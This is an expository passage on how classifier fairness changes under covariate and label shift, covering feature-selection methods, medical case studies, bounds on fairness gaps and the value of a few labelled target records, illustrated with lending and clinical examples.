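For equalized odds, the conditions amount to covariate shift and label shift within groups for the chosen features S. If S includes the group attribute and does not predict the label y perfectly, Bayes' rule then implies that the joint distribution of S and y within each group is the same in both populations, so only the groups' proportions can differ. A classifier that uses only S is therefore exactly as fair in the target as in the source, and the developer can impose the fairness constraint on unweighted source records.

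The algorithm ranks every subset of features by error on the source, picks the one with the lowest error that meets both conditions according to the graph, and trains a fair classifier on it. For demographic parity, equal true positive rates or equal true negative rates, Singh and colleagues prove that this classifier has the lowest worst-case error among fair classifiers, over all populations that meet the conditions.

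The drawback is that many problems have no solution. In the lending example, income fails the second condition under covariate shift and the first under label shift. Dropping income does not help, because group B's overall repayment rate changes too. The method excludes changes in direct causes of the outcome, even though these are a natural setting for covariate shift.

In simulations of the flu example with a large shift, dropping temperature kept accuracy stable but left the classifier very unfair. Adding a fairness constraint corrected this with little loss of accuracy. When the shift was small, dropping temperature reduced accuracy unnecessarily. Singh and colleagues also predicted acute kidney injury for about 24,000 intensive care patients. They reduced the proportion of women in the source from 40% to 25%. They also deleted the results of one blood test for half of the target patients,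 so they knew which test had become unreliable. Without that test as a feature, a fairness constraint reduced the equalized odds violation by 47% and average precision by 0.8%.

A developer normally has to get this knowledge from experts. Except for demographic parity, the conditions can't be tested without labelled target data. Singh and colleagues compare them to the assumption of no unmeasured confounding in causal inference. They recommend leaving an arrow out of the graph only when there is good evidence against it. If the graph includes too many arrows, the algorithm may return no classifier, which they prefer to an unfair one.

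### Medical models in new settings

Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, studied two real-world shifts rather than shifts constructed by resampling. Their first model identified skin conditions from photographs, age and sex. They trained it on 12,024 cases from a teledermatology service in two US states, then tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. They counted a prediction as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 percentage points in the US and 12.86 in Colombia.

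The researchers had labels from both places, so they could test what had changed. The Colombian patients were older. Among patients of the same age and sex, three of the 27 condition categories differed significantly in frequency. The images also differed between patients with the same condition, age and sex. So both P(y | a) and P(x | y, a) changed, which rules out label shift within groups and leaves no particular reason to expect P(y | x, a) to have stayed fixed.

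The second model predicted which intensive care patients would stay longer than three days. Schrouff and colleagues trained it on patients from the general units of a Boston hospital and tested it on patients from the same hospital's cardiac units. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both sets of units, but the model was relatively inaccurate for patients aged 45 to 64 in the general units and relatively accurate for that age group in the cardiac units. The accuracy gap between the sexes grew from 1 point in the general units to 2.7 in the cardiac units.

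Demographics, existing illnesses and treatments all differed between the units. After accounting for these, the tests found no significant difference in length of stay, but a test can miss a real difference. The model also lacked the reason for admission, which the researchers consider a main driver of all the other variables. Because that reason determines which unit a patient enters, it differs between the units, just as savings might differ between the lender's regions without appearing on the form.

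Schrouff and colleagues then adjusted the model's decisions to satisfy equalized odds by age in the general units. The gap there fell almost to zero, but in the cardiac units it rose from 0.05 to 0.16. They did not test importance weighting, and this result is not evidence against it, because correcting fairness only on source data can fail even under pure covariate shift. Feature selection would not have fixed the model either, because under their causal graph no recorded variable met the conditions. Feature selection is also ruled out for the skin model by the change in labels, and selecting individual pixels would make little sense anyway.

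### Limits on how much fairness can change

A developer who can't say exactly what will change may still be able to say how much. Chen and colleagues derive the largest possible fairness gap for shifts of limited size. For demographic parity under covariate shift:

target gap ≤ source gap + Σ √(β(1 − β) × Var(w))

The sum runs over the two groups, β is a group's acceptance rate in the source, and w is the importance weight within the group. In the lending example, group A contributes 0 and group B contributes √(0.25 × 0.16) = 0.20, so the bound equals the actual gap. The bound is much looser for large shifts. If a normal covariate moves by two standard deviations in one group and the acceptance rate is 0.5, that group alone contributes 3.7, although a gap can't exceed 1.

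Under label shift, the corresponding bound is:

target gap ≤ source gap + Σ |change in π| × |TPR − FPR|

This also gives 0.20 for the lender. A more accurate classifier has a larger TPR − FPR, so its demographic parity is more sensitive to label shift. Both bounds are mainly useful before applications arrive, when the lender can only guess how different the new applicants will be. After that, the lender can count acceptances instead.

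For equal opportunity under covariate shift, Chen and colleagues start with a range for each group's true positive rate and calculate the largest gap those ranges allow. Suppose the share of group B with a steady income could be from 30% to 50%, which would put its true positive rate between 0.63 and 0.80. If group A's rate is fixed at 0.80, the gap is at most 0.17.

In American Community Survey data, the equalized odds bounds were, as intended, larger than the gaps that arose between states, and they were tighter for more accurate classifiers. The demographic parity bounds were useful for only some acceptance thresholds. For changes between 2014 and 2018, the label shift bound held and had the right order of magnitude.

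These bounds each assume one type of shift. Chen and colleagues point out that combining them for a shift of both types requires knowledge of the distributions in between. The lender can instead calculate how wrong the covariate-shift assumption would have to be to change its conclusion. If group B's two repayment rates, 0.8 and 0.2, could each be off by 0.05, its true positive rate would lie between 0.56 and 0.71, and the gap with an unchanged group A between 0.09 and 0.24. For the gap to disappear, group B applicants with a steady income would have to repay about 10 percentage points more often, and the others about 10 points less. The lender would need to know more about the region than the applications show to judge whether that is plausible.

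### What a few target labels would add

A small number of target labels can be enough to distinguish covariate shift from label shift. Suppose the lender waits for 20 accepted group B applicants to repay or default. The probability that at least 13 repay is 0.97 under covariate shift but only 0.05 under label shift.

Outcomes from accepted applicants don't show the problem with savings, which affects only people the lender refuses. To learn about them, the lender would have to accept some at random. If it lent to 100 such applicants in group B and 20 repaid, a 95% confidence interval for their repayment rate would run from about 0.12 to 0.28. Even if the lender knew that the rate for accepted applicants was still 0.8, the gap in true positive rates could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.25. Getting this estimate would have meant 80 defaults. A hospital can often get the missing labels more cheaply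 by testing a random sample of patients.

Combining labelled and unlabelled target data makes estimates from a small labelled sample more precise. With the outcomes of 100 random group B applicants, the standard error of the group's true positive rate is about 0.078 under covariate shift. If the lender estimates the two repayment rates separately and combines them using the known shares, 30% and 70%, the standard error falls to about 0.060. This estimate uses no source labels, so it remains valid if covariate shift fails.

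Labels from both populations also allow formal tests of what changed. Chen and colleagues used one to choose between their bounds. They found that four covariates, including race and working hours, had shifted far more than the income label between states, while the label had shifted more than any covariate between 2014 and 2018. Schrouff and colleagues' test weights the two datasets so that the causes of a variable match, then compares the variable's weighted averages. On random halves of the same data, it raised a false alarm about 5% of the time, as intended, but this rate varied more with smaller samples. The test also depends on importance weights, so a large shift reduces its power to detect a failure of covariate shift.

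Target labels are most useful when the shift is large. In the example with 2,000 old records, group B's 60 repayers had an effective sample size of about 22 when the second moment of the weights was e, and about one when it was e⁴. If 20% of group B would also repay in the new region, 110 labelled group B applicants from there would include about 22 repayers, whatever the size of the shift.
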